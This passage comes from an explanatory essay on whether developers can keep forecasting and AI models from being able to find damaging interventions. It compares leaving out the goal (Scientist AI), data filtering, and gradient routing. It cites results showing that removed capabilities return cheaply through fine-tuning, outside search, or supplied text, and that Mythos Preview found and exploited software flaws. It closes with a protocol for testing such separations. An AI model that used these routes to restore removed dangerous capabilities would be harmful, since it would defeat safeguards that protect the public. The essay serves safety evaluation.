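- A *goal* determines which outcome counts as success, in this case a large blackout.

| Part | Can a developer leave it out? | Can someone else put it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast map | Only for situations the model never has to forecast | Yes, by retraining on those situations |
| Knowledge of interventions | Yes, if ordinary forecasts don't depend on it | Yes, with suitable data, text or experiments |
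| Search procedure | Yes | Yes, with a short program, unless the search takes too many forecasts |
| Goal | Yes | Yes, by choosing a forecast objective |

The forecast map and knowledge of interventions overlap. A grid operator's model has to stay accurate when engineers switch lines off for maintenance, so it must contain much of what a saboteur would want to know. Richens and Everitt prove a similar result for agents that choose well after many kinds of intervention. AI weather models that fail to reproduce the growth of tiny disturbances lack some of this knowledge, but their developers didn't intend that.

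### Leaving out the goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes *Scientist AI*, a system without goals of its own. The paper argues that training AI systems to act in the world tends to select for self-preservation, and that a powerful system trying to preserve itself would compete with people. Training AI to imitate people may be no safer, since people are agents too. In Scientist AI, a *world model* generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

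The two-variable example shows what this might look like. When $x_1$ was always −50 times $x_2$, three rules fitted every record, and they gave effects of 0, 5 and −5 for a unit push to $x_2$. A world model of this kind would keep all three rules as candidates, and the inference machine would report all three possible effects of the push with their probabilities, instead of reporting one as certain.

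This design leaves out the goal but is meant to include as much knowledge of interventions as possible, because causal theories describe what happens when something changes. Someone else can then write a search program and supply the goal by choosing how it ranks the results. For example, to find the two most damaging lines to cut in a grid of 1,000, a short program could query the inference machine about each of the 499,500 pairs and rank them by blackout size.

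The program might not even be necessary, because an inference machine that answers every kind of question well has to be able to search. It can answer "what happens if these two lines fail?" with a forecast, but to answer "which two lines would cause the largest blackout?" it has to search for the pair. Its developers could limit it to questions about one named action at a time, but someone could still do the search outside the machine by asking about many actions in turn.

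Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail around AI systems that do act. The guardrail would estimate whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. To do this well, it has to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Anyone who could query it freely could therefore submit thousands of actions and keep those with the highest estimated risk.

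Despite this objection, the proposal can still serve its main purpose, which is to prevent an AI system from pursuing goals that conflict with people's interests. A model that never starts a search on its own is safer in that respect, even if people could misuse it. An outside search can also be impractical, as it would be for the 8.3 trillion combinations of five lines. But leaving out the goal does little to protect against human attackers, because the goal is the easiest part to put back.

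### Leaving out the knowledge

*Data filtering* removes material on a subject before training so that the model never learns it, whereas training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place.

In one of the largest public tests, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then tested the models on harmless questions whose answers indicate knowledge of the subject. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. A milder version used a second program in the last phase of training to keep documents that the list had flagged by mistake.

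The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the removed subject, they scored no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the subject. That is more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

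However, the filtered models could still answer questions that required the missing knowledge if they were given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts how the model processes text on a chosen subject. But no combination of defences they tested withstood further training together with supplied text.

Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving their knowledge of biology. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because useful documents often contain a few unwanted phrases. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about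 a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of a model trained with about a 30th. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

One likely reason for the trend is that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more about each subject, so they lose more when a subject is missing from the training data.

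The results for biological models are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of protein sequences, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without. To test how well each network predicted the effects of mutations, they compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements.

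| Improvement in rank correlation from the smallest to the largest model | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filter therefore blocked most of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of it elsewhere. But one family of viruses accounted for most of the damage, and predictions for some others hardly changed.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Matching the unfiltered model took at most about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. It doesn't include the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and their tests measure how well a model predicts, not whether anyone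 could use it to cause harm.

The two fine-tuning results are more consistent than they look. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' study would cost about 50 dollars in computing time. That study uses "resistant" to mean much more resistant than the alternatives, so a resistant model can still be cheap to attack. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little, but argue that suitable data may be the real bottleneck. The dataset and tests they relied on reportedly cost over 200,000 dollars to make. If they are right, filtering protects best where the removed material is also hard to obtain.

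A filter can also miss material that teaches the same thing indirectly. *ViroBench* (2026) reports that a genome model with 7 billion parameters was highly competitive at classifying viruses even though its training data contained no viral sequences. This may be because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of old viruses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

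All these experiments remove a subject that the ordinary task doesn't need, but forecasting often needs the material that would be removed. The earlier model trained only on records of the two-variable example from after $x_2$ had almost faded to zero learned only that $x_1$ loses a tenth per step. It forecasts such records well but fails whenever $x_2$ is large. If a weather service removed all hurricanes from its training data, its model would probably forecast hurricanes badly, which is when people need it most.

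The missing knowledge can also be very easy to restore, because relearning a coefficient takes much less data than relearning a whole field of knowledge. Given one new record in which $x_1$ goes from 10 to 14 while $x_2$ is 1, the model can attribute 9 of the 14 to $x_1$ and the remaining 5 to $x_2$.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering requires accurate labels, and a developer who wants to give different users different abilities has to train a separate model for each group. *Gradient routing* trains one model on everything but controls which of its parts learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used it to remove knowledge in three steps:

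1. Add extra units to the network.
2. During training, let examples of the unwanted subject change mainly the extra units.
3. Delete the extra units, then train briefly on acceptable data to repair any damage.

Suppose a model of the two-variable example forecasts the next $x_1$ as $a\,x_1 + b\,x_2$. It has learned $a = 0.9$ from quiet records, and $b$ is still zero. The next record has $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 1$, and $x_1$ then rises to 14. The model forecasts 9, so its error is 5. Ordinary training changes each coefficient by the step size times the error times that coefficient's input. With a step size of 0.01, $a$ rises by $0.01 \times 5 \times 10 = 0.5$ and $b$ by $0.01 \times 5 \times 1 = 0.05$.

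Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask, a number chosen for that kind of record. Here the mask is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so $a$ stays at 0.9 and only $b$ changes. With repeated training, $b$ approaches 5 and the complete model is correct. Deleting $b$ then leaves a model that contains no information about $x_2$.

In practice, a developer can't label every relevant example. Gradient routing works better than filtering here because once part of a network has specialised in a subject, unlabelled examples of that subject also tend to change mainly that part. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number inside a language model, and related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that number.

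In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the rest of the network was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, and the share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

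They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. Training needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance. Restoring biology took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject, the same as for a strictly filtered model. It took only 13 million for a model whose developers had tried to erase biology after training.

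In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. An operator can switch any combination of modules on or off, so one training run can serve several groups of users. When the training data was fully labelled, the results closely matched those of models trained separately on filtered data, and the difference between having and lacking a subject grew with model size.

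With labels on only half the data, an 800-million-parameter model trained with gradient routing, then stripped of the relevant modules, still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. For filtering, the figure was 85 per cent. Gradient routing clearly did better, but 60 per cent is still a lot. Much of it probably reflects general language skills, which both models share, so this measure can't establish what either could do with the subject.

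Anyone who has the modules can turn them back on, so a developer has to delete them before publishing the model and protect any complete copy. Roland and colleagues tested how much of the removed capability returns with further training, but they used only about half a million tokens and expect more data to restore more of it.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead applies gradient routing to existing models, adding small components that absorb what the model learns in further training. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 32 billion for learning from examples. Because the original model stays frozen, deleting a component can remove behaviour learned in the further training but not anything the model learned earlier.

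Roland and colleagues warn that abilities that overlap too much may be impossible to separate with any method. In the two-variable model, for example, deleting $b$ removes the knowledge of how to push $x_1$ through $x_2$, but also makes the forecast wrong by 5 at every step when $x_2$ is 1. Removing a module can't preserve the forecasts and change the sensitivities at the same states, for the same reason that rewriting the program can't. Routing is more promising for something like a language model, where knowledge of how to attack a system may be separate from what most users need to know.

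### Evidence that the abilities arrive together

A developer may produce a model that can find vulnerabilities without training it to do so, and the clearest evidence comes from software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

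Other tests fit this account. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" over the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on many general benchmarks. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and also found it a step up in cybersecurity, when AI models were already improving rapidly.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to find flaws without being deliberately trained to do so. It is weaker evidence that a model that predicts program behaviour well will also be able to find flaws, because reasoning, coding and the capacity to work alone improved together. A model can also learn about flaws from public code and text, which contain many descriptions of past flaws and their repairs. The account of how Anthropic trained the model comes from Anthropic itself.

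Much of what Carlini and colleagues' search relied on came from outside the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it had a result. The request supplied the goal. Running the program replaced much of the forecasting, because the model could test a guess instead of predicting exactly what would happen. For many flaws, an existing tool could confirm the result automatically.

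The researchers also repeated the search many times. In about a thousand runs, which cost less than 20,000 dollars in total, they found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings. A forecaster that ignored this flaw would have been right about practically all ordinary network traffic that whole time, so its accuracy on that traffic would not have shown that it could find the flaw.

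The ability to find flaws is also not identical to the ability to exploit them. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at turning them into attacks. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. The gap narrowed sharply with the next model, Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times in the same test.

A more direct study would measure prediction and flaw-finding separately. Researchers could ask several models to predict the outputs of the same programs for given inputs, then give each model the same number of attempts to find planted flaws. If the models that predict better also find more flaws, both abilities might still come from general intelligence. To test for a causal link, researchers could further train one model to predict the outputs of ordinary programs, with no security material, and see whether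 it finds more flaws than an otherwise identical model without that training.

Even a clear improvement would only show what happens when nobody tries to separate forecasting from vulnerability-finding. The filtering experiments show that abilities can sometimes be separated even if they normally develop together, at least until someone retrains the model. Showing that two abilities can't be separated would take either a proof, like the bound on effects larger than twice the forecast error, or many serious attempts that failed.

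### Testing whether a separation holds

A developer who claims to have built a forecaster without this capacity should compare it with an ordinary model of the same size and design, on a system whose weak points are already known. That could be a simulation with an adjoint or a program with planted flaws. The tests should then run in this order:

1. **Measure forecasting skill.** Include rare and extreme conditions as well as the average, because a filter may have damaged exactly those forecasts.
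2. **Ask the model for weak points.** Try each suggestion on the test system, and score its effect there as a share of the largest known effect. Compare this with random changes of the same size.
3. **Attach an outside search tool.** Give it the model's gradients and many starting points, with the same limits for both models. If this restores the ability, the developer left out only the search.
4. **Supply the missing knowledge.** Put relevant text or measurements in the model's input and repeat the search, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their supplied passages.
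5. **Retrain the model modestly.** Use increasing amounts of the removed material, and record how much data, money and time it takes to match the ordinary model. Then combine retraining with the search tool and the supplied knowledge.
6. **Retrain on permitted material too.** When Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered model further on mutations in non-viral proteins only, it closed 63 per cent of the original gap on viral ones.

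*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses a similar before-and-after design for Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left many viruses out of its training data. The paper examines the network's internal activity as well as its output, since a model can contain information that its ordinary output doesn't reveal.

Here is how three models of the two-variable system would do. The goal is to use a push of size 1 to change $x_1$ as much as possible six steps later.

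| Model | Forecast error on quiet records | Share of the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all records | None | 100% |
| Trained only on quiet records | About 1% | 4% |
| The same, after one record with $x_2 = 1$ | None | 100% |

An attacker who relied on the model trained on quiet records would push $x_1$ and do much worse than by pushing in a random direction. In the first test, the model would forecast quiet records well but fail when $x_2$ is large. In the second, it would find almost nothing, and an outside search tool using the model would do no better, because the model's forecasts don't depend on $x_2$. Only the new record shows how little protection the model offers.

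The amount of training needed to restore a filtered model should also be compared with the amount needed to train a new model on the removed material. If the two were similar, the published model would give an attacker little extra help. Restoring the largest filtered protein model took no more than 1.4 billion tokens of further training, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion in its original training. An attacker who started from the published model would therefore avoid nearly all the work of training one that size.
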